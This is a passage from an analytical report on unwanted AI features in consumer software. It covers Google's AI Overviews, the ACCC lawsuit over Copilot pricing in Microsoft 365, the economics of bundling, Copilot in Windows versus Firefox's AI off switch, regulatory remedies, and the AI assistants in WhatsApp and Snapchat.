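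Google has some reason to prevent this, because it needs good pages. As Belleflamme points out, a platform that takes too much from the people who create its value ends up with less to take. But competition from chatbots weakens that incentive. If Google removed its overviews to protect publishers, people might take their questions to ChatGPT, and the publishers would lose the visits anyway.

Paying for content could break the spiral for some publishers. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to be better at negotiating deals than small ones, and warn that those who succeed may become financially dependent on Google. They add that answers could also get worse if many good publishers withhold their work, because the overviews would have to draw on what is left.

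To show that the spiral was happening, researchers would need evidence for each step. They could compare subjects where overviews appear often with similar subjects where they are rare, and check whether sites covering the first group cut more staff or published less original work. Page counts would be a poor measure, because a publisher can use AI to produce more pages while doing less reporting. For Wikipedia, they could repeat the comparison between languages, counting edits instead of visits. They would then need to check whether overviews on the affected subjects had become less accurate or had started to rely on older pages. Improvements in how models summarise could hide a decline in the source pages for years. The clearest warning would probably come from questions about recent local events, which a model can't answer reliably unless someone has reported on them.

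## Copilot and the price of Microsoft 365

It is easier to put a price on an unwanted AI feature in office software, which customers pay for, than on an unwanted AI Overview in Google Search, which is free. Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and other programs, along with online file storage. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the two Australian plans for home use, Personal and Family, and announced price increases for both. It did the same in the rest of the world in January 2025, with increases that varied by country.

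A year after the Australian announcement, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Microsoft. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. They had a third choice, a "Classic" version of each plan with the old features at the old price. The regulator does not claim that adding AI or raising the price was illegal.

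| Plan | Yearly price before, and for Classic | Yearly price with Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | 45.9% |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | 28.8% |

### What Microsoft told subscribers

The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024 and let it renew automatically. In a blog post that October, Microsoft said it was raising prices to reflect a decade of improvements and to pay for future ones. On 9 January 2025 it emailed the customer to say that the plan would include AI features and cost A$159 from April. On 13 April it emailed again to say it would charge the new price unless the customer cancelled at least two days before the renewal date. It charged the customer A$159 on 19 April.

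Neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned the Classic plans. To find them, a customer had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The regulator learned about this from customers who had started to cancel. It alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans so that more people would pay for Copilot.

If all 2.7 million subscribers paid the increase for one year, Microsoft would receive an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, depending on how many had each plan. The true figure must be lower because some people cancelled or switched to the Classic plan.

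### The apology and the defence

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised by email and offered refunds. Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* reports that the company admitted its plans and pricing had been unclear and had fallen short of its standards. According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, customers could switch to Classic and get a refund, or do nothing and stay on their current plan, so anyone who ignored the email kept paying for Copilot.

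Microsoft has been less apologetic in court. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that the blog post and emails left out the Classic plans, but denies that this misled anyone. It calls Classic a "retention offer" for people who were about to leave, which would receive no further AI features and would eventually be withdrawn. It also argues that regular new features are the essence of a software subscription, so Copilot was just the latest of many improvements.

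That argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it described the choice as it did. A customer who accepts that software changes would still want to know about a cheaper plan before paying 46% more. Maddocks also expects Microsoft to struggle to persuade the court, because Australian judges look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer.

Microsoft's argument is stronger for January 2025, when it published a blog post and a support article saying that subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time. Many had not yet renewed at the higher price, but they had no particular reason to look for a blog post when Microsoft had already emailed them about their renewal.

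Microsoft also says these were its first Australian price rises for the home plans in about a decade, apart from exchange-rate adjustments, so part of the increase could be catching up with inflation. But it still offered the old features for A$109 to customers who were about to leave.

The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the period. Three times the benefit exceeds A$50 million once the benefit passes about A$16.7 million, the extra amount 333,000 Personal subscribers would pay in a year. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

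Two European regulators have opened similar investigations. In June 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) said Microsoft seemed to have moved customers to a more expensive plan by default, after giving them fragmented information. It is considering whether this was an "aggressive practice", one that unduly restricts a consumer's freedom to choose. In Britain, the CMA opened a case on 27 July. Subscribers there received Copilot free until their next renewal, when Microsoft automatically moved them to a higher-priced plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the same concern as in Australia, that Microsoft obscured a cheaper Classic plan. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), says the regulator has made no finding.

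### Why a company may prefer one price

Bundling means supplying a new feature only together with a product people already use. A company could instead sell the feature as an optional extra, which sounds fairer and would let it charge enthusiasts more. A simple example shows why it may not want to. Suppose a company has two customers, Ana and Ben, who would pay at most these amounts per year:

| | Office programs | AI assistant | Both |
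|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $110 | $50 | $160 |
| Ben | $150 | $10 | $160 |

If the company sells the two products separately, its best price for the office programs is $110. Both customers buy at that price, so it collects $220, whereas only Ben would buy at $150. Its best price for the assistant is $50, which only Ana pays, bringing its total income to $270. If it sells only the bundle, it can charge both customers $160 and collect $320.

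Ana pays $160 whether the programs and the assistant are sold separately or together. Ben used to pay $110 for programs he valued at $150, a gain of $40. Now he pays $50 more for an assistant he values at $10, which wipes out that gain. The company earns more from the bundle because Ana and Ben both value it at $160, even though they value its parts differently. With separate prices, the company can't charge Ben more for the programs without losing Ana as a buyer.

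An AI assistant also costs money to run. If it costs $20 a year per customer, the company still makes more by bundling ($280) than by selling separately ($250). But it now spends $20 to give Ben something he thinks is worth $10. If people who don't want the assistant never use it, the cost and the waste are both smaller.

Bundling can also help customers. If the company added the assistant and raised the price by only $10, to $120, Ben would be no worse off and Ana would save $40. The company would earn $30 less than from separate sales (before running costs), so it would probably make this offer only under pressure from a competitor. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) mentions convenience and discounts as benefits of bundles. Whether Ben loses depends on how much the price rises and whether he can buy the programs alone.

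The example also shows why a company might keep a cheaper plan quiet. Suppose it offers the bundle for $160 and the programs alone for $110. If Ben knows about both, he chooses the programs alone and the company collects $270 in total. If he knows only about the bundle, it collects $320. But if he gets annoyed and begins to cancel, showing him the cheaper plan can keep $110 that the company would otherwise lose. Retention offers follow this logic, and they work best when most customers never hear of them. Microsoft's actions fit this pattern, whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone.

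Bundling can harm a rival even when customers like the bundle. Suppose Ana needs only one assistant and values a rival's at $60. If Microsoft's version costs $50 extra, she would pay the rival up to $60. Once she has Microsoft's assistant, the rival's is worth only $10 more to her than the one she has, so the rival can charge at most $10. A better product may therefore earn too little to stay on the market.

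### Google's smaller increase

In January 2025, Google made a similar change to Workspace, its suite of Gmail, Docs and other programs for organisations. A company on the Business Standard plan previously paid $12 a month per employee and could add the Gemini assistant for another $20. Google included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14. Companies that wanted the assistant for everyone saved $18 a month per employee, while those that didn't want it paid $2 more, a rise of about 17%. Administrators could turn the AI features off, but the price stayed the same.

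Google's bundle saved a company money if it would otherwise have bought the Gemini add-on for more than a tenth of its staff. With 100 employees, the old plan cost $1,200 a month plus $20 for each person with Gemini, and the new one cost $1,400. The bundle was therefore a much better deal for a moderately interested customer than Microsoft's was for an uninterested one, although Google's was for businesses and Microsoft's for homes.

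Google may have cut the price to compete with Microsoft, or because few companies were buying the add-on. Bundling also lets a company tell investors that millions of customers have its AI, the same incentive Doctorow sees behind the buttons in Google's apps. Whatever the reason, the number of people who have a bundled assistant is a poor measure of how many wanted it.

### Whether Copilot is useful

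Adding Copilot didn't remove anything from Word or Excel, and Maddocks mentions that Microsoft let users disable it from January 2025. For people who turned it off, only the price got worse. People who kept it may have received good value, but the best evidence on this comes from workplaces, which use a more extensive version of Copilot than the home plans include.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by three economists at Microsoft and one at Harvard Business School, reports the largest randomised trial of Copilot. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies over six months, and the researchers chose at random who got access. In the second half, those who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did. The random assignment makes the result on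 email convincing, but the result doesn't show whether the emails were good.

Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to more than two working weeks a year. These were their own estimates, and there was no control group. People who enjoy a new tool may overestimate the time it saves or forget to subtract the time they spend checking its output.

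The UK Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial in the same months, with 1,000 licences, and examined the results more closely. Most users were satisfied. In observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and better than people without it. They made presentations faster but worse, and their data analysis in Excel was slower and worse. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive. But the comparison involved few people, and a three-month trial could easily miss a change in the department's output.

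These trials used AI models from 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what Copilot can do now, especially in Excel. But they show that it was already useful for routine writing when Microsoft raised its prices. Copilot would be worth A$50 a year to someone who writes a lot, even if it saved them only an hour or two, but not to someone who opens Word twice a year to update a CV.

Businesses could generally decide whether to buy the full version, and most didn't. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats, or about one for every 30 of the roughly 450 million Microsoft 365 business seats. This ratio understates demand, because the business version initially cost $30 a month, far more than the increase for households, and many business licences include a more limited chatbot. It still suggests that many home subscribers would have declined Copilot if Microsoft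 had asked them, as the ACCC believes.

### Software without advertisers

In Doctorow's strict sense, enshittification needs a second group for the company to favour at its users' expense, and Microsoft 365's home plans don't have one. Subscribers pay Microsoft directly, including the extra A$50, with no advertisers or publishers in between. On this view, Microsoft added something to a product and charged more for it, as sellers have always done. If it misled people about the price, consumer law already covers that.

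The objection is right about the home plans. In the business version, the companies that write software to work with Microsoft's form a partial second side. In its *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the CMA says the popularity of Microsoft's business software may attract developers, which could let Microsoft set the standards they must follow while also competing with them. A start-up whose AI assistant needs access to people's Outlook messages depends on Microsoft much as a shop on Amazon depends on Amazon. But the strict theory also requires that Microsoft first favoured these developers at its users' expense and then turned against them, which the CMA does not allege.

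Krugman's version of the theory fits better because it requires only one group of customers. About ten years of stable prices followed by a 46% increase looks like the penetration pricing he describes. However, Office was already the standard when the subscriptions began, so Microsoft did not need low prices to make it popular, though it may have needed them to persuade people who had bought Office once to start paying every year.

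### What keeps people subscribed

A one-sided product can still lock people in, and a price rise can be enough to do it even if the software doesn't change. Suppose someone values Microsoft 365 at A$200 a year, has no use for Copilot, and values a free alternative at A$60. At A$109, Microsoft 365 leaves them A$91 better off, so they have no reason to switch. At A$159, it leaves them only A$41 better off, so the free alternative is better by A$19 a year. They will still stay if switching seems like more than A$19 worth of trouble, which an afternoon of transferring files easily could be.

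Some of that trouble comes from files, because complicated Word and Excel documents may lose their layout or stop working properly in other programs, and a household may have years of documents and photographs in Microsoft's online storage. A student whose teacher comments in Word, or a freelancer whose clients send Excel files, also has a reason to keep using the same programs. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said the programs have "limited substitutes" as a package and that many people would not cancel lightly. Subscribers could find the Classic plan only by starting to cancel, so the people most dependent on Microsoft 365 were probably the least likely to find it.

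Organisations have more to lose by moving. The CMA cites the European Commission's view that business customers are locked in by the cost of retraining staff and installing new software, doubts about whether rival products will work with Microsoft's other products, and contracts that typically last three years. Microsoft disagrees with the Commission's preliminary conclusions. The CMA also estimates that Microsoft has earned very high profit margins on this kind of software, which suggests that customers have trouble negotiating lower prices. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026), which may have an interest in tougher rules, cited the research firm Gartner in telling the regulator that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office software in businesses. More than 20 million people in Britain use Microsoft's software at work.

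Contracts can also make software hard to leave. TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* notes that the CMA is also investigating whether early termination fees at Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, unfairly bound customers to their plans. Adobe sets this switching cost itself, whereas Word is hard to leave mostly because so many people use it.

AI agents may take over the work of moving files, but AI could also strengthen this lock-in. The CMA points out that AI features can learn from how people use them and become more valuable over time. If Copilot has learned how a company writes its reports and where it keeps everything, moving to a competitor would mean starting again with an assistant that lacks this information.

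### Letting businesses leave Copilot out

The CMA is considering whether Microsoft has enough power over business software to justify special rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving the company strategic market status, which it had already given Google in search. According to its *Proposed decision* (2026), it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA plans to examine further whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. The investigation covers organisations, not home users.

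After a European antitrust investigation into the bundling of Teams, its program for meetings and messages, Microsoft agreed to sell its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price, and it has voluntarily done so worldwide. A similar rule for Copilot would require Microsoft to openly offer businesses a cheaper version without it, an option Australian households found only when they started to cancel. The effect would depend on the discount. If leaving Copilot out saved only $1 a month per employee, few companies would bother, and rival assistants would still have to compete with one that customers could include for $1.

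## Refusing AI features in Windows and Firefox

Microsoft also added Copilot to Windows 11 at no extra charge, so users complained about the buttons instead of the price. In Doctorow's theory, lock-in lets a company worsen its product without losing customers, so Microsoft should have been able to ignore the complaints. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, should have had to listen, because its users can install another browser in a few minutes. Both companies gave way after a backlash against their AI plans in late 2025, but Mozilla did so sooner and more completely.

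### Copilot spreads through Windows

Microsoft first added Copilot to Windows 11 in September 2023 and announced a Copilot key for keyboards in early 2024. Later that year it launched Copilot+ PCs, which have an extra processor for AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft's new AI tools hit Windows* (2025), the PCs came with only a handful of AI features, including the "oft-delayed" Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what appears on the screen.

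On 16 October 2025, Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) announced new features for ordinary computers, "with Copilot at the center of it all". People could start a conversation by saying "Hey Copilot", and Copilot Vision could comment on the documents or games they had open. According to Dataconomy, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, told reporters that the company wanted to "rewrite the entire operating system around AI".

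Microsoft had ended standard support for Windows 10 two days earlier. People could keep using it, but they would eventually stop getting security fixes, and many older computers can't run Windows 11. Fortune (2025) quotes a campaigner at the consumer group PIRG, who called this a security and environmental problem. Microsoft was therefore promoting Copilot just as Windows 11 became harder to avoid.

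On 10 November, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, posted on X that it was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. The post drew more than 400 replies, almost all of them hostile, according to The Stack (2025). Windows Latest's *Windows is turning into an Agentic OS* (2025) reports that Davuluri then turned off replies.

Five days later, he replied to Gergely Orosz, who writes a popular newsletter for software engineers and had said that developers had no reason to consider Windows. Davuluri wrote that Microsoft had a lot of work to do and wanted developers to choose Windows. Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash* notes that he acknowledged problems such as inconsistent dialog boxes, which have nothing to do with AI.

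### What Microsoft removed and what it kept

On 20 March 2026, Davuluri announced in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) that the company was "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Notepad had been a simple text editor, but Windows Latest (2026) complained that it now generated text with AI and advertised Copilot and Microsoft 365. *Trust But Verify*, a commentary on the technology site Thurrott, called the announcement a curious mixture of the specific and the vague. It also noted that Davuluri had addressed his message to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test new versions, rather than to all customers.

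On 1 May, Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) reported that the company had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos. In Notepad, it had only replaced the Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools". In the post, Microsoft also promised quieter widgets but did not mention removing Copilot from them.

More cuts followed in the second half of the year. In August Microsoft disabled a new "Ask Copilot" feature in the taskbar. Windows Central's *Windows 11 Ask Copilot Taskbar feature removed* connects this to Microsoft's plan for a single Copilot app. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*, says Microsoft was removing the Teams shortcut, which opened a stripped-down version of Copilot, to make Copilot less fragmented. In October Microsoft let people reassign the Copilot key, as Kashif (2026) notes in *20 Cool New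 Upgrades Your Windows 11 PC Is Getting*. It also announced that it would remove eight Copilot commands from the right-click menu for OneDrive files from mid-November. Tamindir's *Microsoft Copilot'u Windows 11'de Bir Yerden Daha Kaldırıyor* (2026) adds that "Ask Copilot" would stay in that menu.

Most of these changes removed a way of opening Copilot and left the AI in place. At a trade fair in Berlin in September, Microsoft said it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows, according to *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026). The changes still help people whose main complaint was clutter or accidental clicks, but do little for those who object to having AI in the operating system at all.

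Microsoft also brought Copilot back to some computers. Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026) reports that in April the company let people remove Copilot from Windows 11 after public pressure. In mid-June it began installing Copilot with updates to the business version of Microsoft 365. Administrators could prevent this, but the settings were in several places. Home users were not affected, and neither were businesses in the European Union.

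### Firefox's off switch

In November 2025 Mozilla also announced an optional "AI Window" with a built-in assistant, according to ICAI's *Mozilla Unveils “AI Window” in Firefox* (2025). The following month its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked in interviews about bringing AI into Firefox, and many users were angry. A former Mozilla employee, writing on hidde.blog, thought the features were fairly sensible but "sighed audibly" at the news that Firefox would become an "AI browser". The writer had already switched to a fork of Firefox, a version that other developers had adapted to leave out the AI.

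In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) says he had told interviewers that Firefox's AI features were optional, but that he deserved the backlash anyway. Mozilla hurried to add a way to turn them all off. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced this option for Firefox 148, which came out on 24 February 2026.

A single setting in the desktop browser, "Block AI enhancements", turns off Firefox's generative AI and hides promotions for it. Help Net Security's *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features* lists five features that people can also control separately:

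- translation of web pages
- written descriptions of images in PDF files
- suggestions for grouping tabs
- previews that summarise a linked page
- a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude

The block applies to features Mozilla adds later, and OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that updates will not undo it. According to AlternativeTo's *Firefox 148 has been released and finally introduces an AI controls panel*, blocking a feature also deletes any AI model Firefox has stored on the computer for that feature. Extensions, small programs that people add to a browser, can no longer use Firefox's own AI but can still use outside services. The setting does not affect AI supplied by websites, so someone who blocks AI in Firefox will still see AI Overviews on Google.

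Firefox 148's AI features are most likely available by default, though reports disagree. heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* says the block is on when people first install this version, and Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) also says users have to opt in to AI. But Enzor-DeMeo writes that about 1% of users turned AI off completely in the months after the release, which would make little sense if it had been off already. Firefox distinguishes between "available" features, which people can use if they want to, and "enabled" ones, so features that are available by default aren't necessarily all running.

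Another 3% of users turned off particular features, usually those closest to generative AI. Enzor-DeMeo concludes that people value being able to turn the features off even if they don't do so. The figures also fit the less flattering explanation that most people never open the settings. But many people have gone to the trouble of blocking advertisements, so they do act when something bothers them enough. Firefox's AI features probably bother most of its users much less than advertising does.

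The 1% may understate how many people object. Those who disliked AI most may have left for a Firefox fork before the switch arrived. Enzor-DeMeo also doesn't explain how Mozilla counted. If it relied on data that Firefox sends back, it would have missed people who turn off such reporting, and they may be unusually likely to turn off AI too. The figures also can't be used to estimate how many people would switch off Microsoft's Copilot, which was harder to ignore than Firefox's optional tools.

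Mozilla is also still adding AI to Firefox. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) describes an optional mode that can summarise pages, help with research and remember things about the user. According to OMG! Ubuntu, Mozilla now judges its success partly by how much revenue its AI features bring in, which gives it a financial interest in AI.

### Whether lock-in explains the difference

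Mozilla released its switch about two months after the backlash. Microsoft took four months to promise fewer buttons and was still removing buttons a year later. In its three 2026 posts about Windows quality, Microsoft did not offer a setting that turns off all the AI in Windows.

Lock-in plausibly explains part of the difference between Windows and Firefox. Microsoft says Windows has more than a billion users. Leaving it usually means buying an Apple computer or installing Linux, a free operating system, and then replacing any programs that don't work there. Firefox has a small share of the browser market, and other browsers are free and can copy its bookmarks. Anyone may also modify Firefox's code, so an unhappy user can move to a fork, a modified version that is almost the same browser without the AI. Because the alternatives are nearly as good as Firefox and switching is easy, even a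 small annoyance could make people leave.

But Microsoft did respond, so the simplest version of the prediction is wrong. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, says sales figures from the Christmas season confirmed that AI features had not helped to sell more Windows computers. If the buttons weren't selling computers, Microsoft lost little by removing some of them, which may be why it did. It was also tidying up a confusing set of Copilots, which it might have done even without complaints.

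Davuluri's choice of whom to answer fits the theory better. Software developers can leave Windows more easily than most people because many of their tools also run on Apple computers and Linux. Other companies also need them to write programs for Windows, so Windows would become less useful to everyone else if they left. A company with locked-in customers still has to listen to the few who can leave, especially if others depend on them.

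The difference between the two companies also has explanations that don't involve lock-in. Mozilla belongs to a non-profit foundation and has long advertised Firefox as the browser that respects people's choices, so forcing AI on users would have damaged its main selling point. Mozilla also had only a handful of AI features to control. A comparison of just two companies can't show how much of the difference came from lock-in and how much from these other causes.

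A closer comparison is between businesses in France and the United States, which use the same Microsoft software and would find it about equally hard to replace. Only the American businesses got Copilot automatically. Ferra.ru says the media attribute the exception to European competition law, and Microsoft had already had to change how it bundled Teams in Europe. If that explanation is right, the law protected European customers who were about as locked in as the American ones.

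### Removing a feature or turning it off

The Norwegian Consumer Council supports "device neutrality", the principle that people should be able to install any operating system, app store or app on a device they own, and remove any software that came with it. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires "gatekeepers", the very large companies it singles out for special rules, to allow some of this.

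A right to remove software would apply most clearly to separate programs, such as the Copilot app in Windows or the Gemini app on a phone. It would help less with AI built into another program, because people who want to get rid of "Writing Tools" may still want to keep Notepad. Those features need an off switch like Mozilla's.

Off switches also create work for the company. Five features with three settings each can produce 243 combinations (3⁵), any of which might go wrong. Mozilla can test most of its features separately because translation has little to do with tab groups, but separate testing is harder when AI features depend on each other. An off switch also benefits people who don't use it, because the company knows they can if the feature becomes more annoying. Ad blockers restrain websites in the same way. The company may still think the effort is wasted if only 1% of people use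 the switch.

An off switch also leaves the price alone, so it is no remedy for the higher cost of Microsoft 365.

### Moving and staying in touch

Two of the Norwegian Consumer Council's other proposals would make it easier to leave a service. One is data portability, which lets people take their messages, photos, playlists and contacts to another service. European law already requires this to some extent, but the Council says companies hide the option in menus or charge for it. The Council wants tools that transfer everything automatically.

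Portability would have helped most with AI in office software, where people have years of files and settings to move. It would have made almost no difference to AI Overviews, because someone who switches search engines has hardly anything to move. The tools must be built and maintained, and they carry some risk to privacy. A person's messages contain what other people wrote, and a thief who breaks into an account could use the tools to copy everything at once.

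Interoperability would let people leave a service without losing touch with those who stay, just as someone with a Gmail address can write to someone who uses Outlook. The Digital Markets Act requires it of some messaging services, and the Council wants to extend the requirement to social media. It would matter most for AI features in messaging apps and social feeds, where other people are the main reason to stay, and would not help someone annoyed by an AI button in Notepad.

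Interoperability can make a service slower to improve, since a new feature may have to wait until other companies support it. The Council suggests keeping the shared standards as small as possible. Each connected service also creates another place where messages could leak or spam could get in. The Council accepts that interoperability does not guarantee good security by itself, so it wants separate consumer protection rules.

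### A right to modify software

Doctorow thinks the most effective remedy is to let people change a service without the company's permission, which is usually called adversarial interoperability. Examples include Facebook's tool for reading MySpace messages and the cheap ink cartridges that other companies make for HP printers. He wants to repeal the anti-circumvention laws, which forbid breaking the digital locks on software and devices.

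Ordinary copyright law prohibits unauthorised copying, but anti-circumvention law can also make it illegal to break a digital lock, even for someone who doesn't want to copy anything. Section 1201, the American version, also forbids supplying tools for this. Every three years, US officials can grant exemptions that let people break certain locks themselves, but not give others a tool for doing it. Most people couldn't make their own tool, so an exemption is often of little use to them.

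On the web, which has no such locks, people can hide AI features themselves. Google sends the browser instructions for what to display on its search page, and browsers let extensions change that page. An extension can therefore find the AI Overview and hide it. Agarwal and Sen used this method in their experiment on Google Search.

An app on a phone is much harder to change, because it arrives as a finished program and the phone normally stops other apps from altering what it displays. To hide the AI button, someone would usually have to take the app apart, change it and rebuild it, and might also have to break its encryption. They would then need a way to distribute the new version. The Norwegian Consumer Council says neither Apple nor Google allows most ad-blocking software in its app store, so the two companies would probably also reject a tool that hid their own AI features.

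Repealing the anti-circumvention laws would reduce the legal risk for developers, but they would still need technical access and a way to reach users. Device neutrality would help them reach users by letting people use other app stores. The Council also wants gatekeepers to allow add-ons, which would modify apps the way browser extensions modify websites. An add-on could hide an AI assistant, block advertisements or reorder a social feed. Since most people don't want to adjust their own software, the Council suggests that organisations could make add-ons for the groups they represent.

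These changes would have helped users most with AI Overviews in Google's phone app and assistants inside social apps. They could not stop a company from running AI on its own computers. For example, an add-on might hide a summary of someone's messages, but only after the company had produced it.

The main objection is security. An extension that can hide an AI Overview may also be able to read everything on the search page, and a dishonest developer could sell that information. A modified app is riskier, because users have to trust their account to whoever rebuilt it. Digital locks can also make cheating in games and illegal copying harder. A narrower reform could allow people to break locks only for lawful purposes, which would leave the laws against piracy and fraud in place. Add-ons with limited permissions would be safer than rebuilt apps, though someone would have to check them.

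Modified software also needs constant maintenance. Google can change its search page at any time and break an extension that hides AI overviews, and the extension's developer may be a volunteer. The problem is more serious for a Firefox fork, because its developers have to copy Mozilla's security fixes quickly or their users may be easier to hack. If a modified program fails, the original company may also refuse to help.

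### Enforcement and public spending

The Norwegian Consumer Council thinks European governments already have many of the laws they need but enforce them too weakly. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over a system that made people either pay or let it use their data for advertising. Meta took in about €43.6 billion in the third quarter of that year, so the fine equalled about ten hours of revenue. The Council wants larger fines that continue until a company complies, and in serious cases it wants companies to be forced to sell parts of their business.

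Enforcement is best suited to features that involve a hidden price or an unwanted installation, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365. The Council would also stop large companies from tying smaller services to their main ones, and cites Google's use of search to promote Gemini. Such a rule could have changed AI Overviews too, but regulators would have to decide when an AI summary is a separate product and when it is a better way to search. If they got this wrong, people could lose something useful. The European exception caused much less inconvenience, because businesses that wanted Copilot only had to install it themselves.

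The Council also wants governments to buy software that others can inspect and adapt. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's office programs with LibreOffice, a free alternative. It expects to save €15 million a year in licences and to recover the one-off cost of €9 million in about seven months. Switching would let a government avoid Copilot and its price, and the savings could pay for improvements that other users would get for free. But free software still needs people to maintain it, and staff may lose time learning new programs or repairing documents that don't convert properly.

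## Meta AI inside WhatsApp

Messaging apps are harder to leave than browsers or office programs, because the sender and the recipient must use the same app. A person who dislikes WhatsApp, which Meta owns, can install a free alternative such as Signal in a minute, but will probably have to keep WhatsApp for the friends and school groups that use nothing else. Groups are especially hard to move. If each of eight people in a family chat is 80% likely to agree to switch, and they decide independently, the chance that all eight agree is about 17% (0.8⁸).

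In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new privacy terms, which many people wrongly thought would let Facebook read their messages. Tens of millions joined Signal and Telegram, though they could do so without leaving WhatsApp. WhatsApp postponed the terms by three months and then introduced them. By 2025 it had more than three billion monthly users.

The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other apps that ask to connect. Meta announced the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Both are little known, and people who switch to them can message friends on WhatsApp only if those friends agree to receive messages from the new app.

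### The button and the search box

Meta AI is an assistant that answers questions, writes text and makes images. It reached WhatsApp users in Brazil in October 2024 and in Italy in March 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) objected that Meta had pre-installed it without users requesting it, placed it prominently on the screen and built it into the search bar. People who open the search bar to find a contact or an old message now see an invitation to ask the AI a question. A round blue button above the list of chats also opens the assistant, and anyone in a group chat can bring it in by typing "@Meta AI".

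When Europeans complained in April 2025, WhatsApp called the assistant "entirely optional", since nobody has to write to it. Users could delete their conversation with it, but they couldn't remove the button or take the AI out of the search bar. People who ignore it lose a little screen space and occasionally tap it by mistake, which is less intrusive than an AI Overview.

The Italian authority worried more about the people who do use it. Meta AI's answers appear to become more useful as it learns about a person, so users may come to depend on it. They would then be locked in by what the assistant knows about them as well as by their friends, and might not switch to a better assistant released a year later. The authority described this as a risk and has not shown that it happened.

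### Paying to remove Snapchat's assistant

Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, went further than WhatsApp. It gave its My AI chatbot to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone else in April, and pinned it above users' friends in their chat list. For a long time, only subscribers to Snapchat+, which cost $3.99 a month in 2023, could remove the chatbot.

Many users were furious. The research firm Sensor Tower found that three-quarters of American App Store reviews in the week after My AI's release gave Snapchat one star, compared with about 35% in the first three months of the year. Reviewers are not typical users, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden change. Still, Snapchat's maker, Snap, said in June 2023 that 150 million people had sent My AI more than 10 billion messages, an average of about 67 each, which is too many to explain by accidental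 taps.

Charging for removal gives a company a reason to make a feature hard to ignore, because people are unlikely to pay to remove something they barely notice. Snapchat+ included many other extras, so we can't tell how many people bought it to remove My AI. Snapchat users who wanted My AI gone were about as locked in as WhatsApp users, because in both cases their friends used the same app.

### What Meta AI can read

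WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them, and Meta AI has not changed this. In 2025 a widely shared warning falsely claimed that Meta AI read everyone's chats unless they turned on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. The assistant receives what people send it, such as a question in its own chat, a group message that mentions it, or a friend's message that someone forwards. Advanced Chat Privacy protects users mainly from other people in a chat, rather than from Meta, by preventing anyone in the chat from exporting the conversation or using its messages with Meta AI.

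Meta can read ordinary conversations with Meta AI in WhatsApp because Meta is the recipient, and encryption doesn't hide a message from its recipient. Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that Meta can't read anything in WhatsApp.

Some optional AI features do need to read private chats. One of them summarises unread messages on Meta's servers, using a system called Private Processing. According to Meta's technical description, it works roughly like this:

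1. The phone checks cryptographic evidence that the server is running approved software in a sealed-off part of its hardware, which Meta's staff cannot look into.
2. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the sealed area hold.
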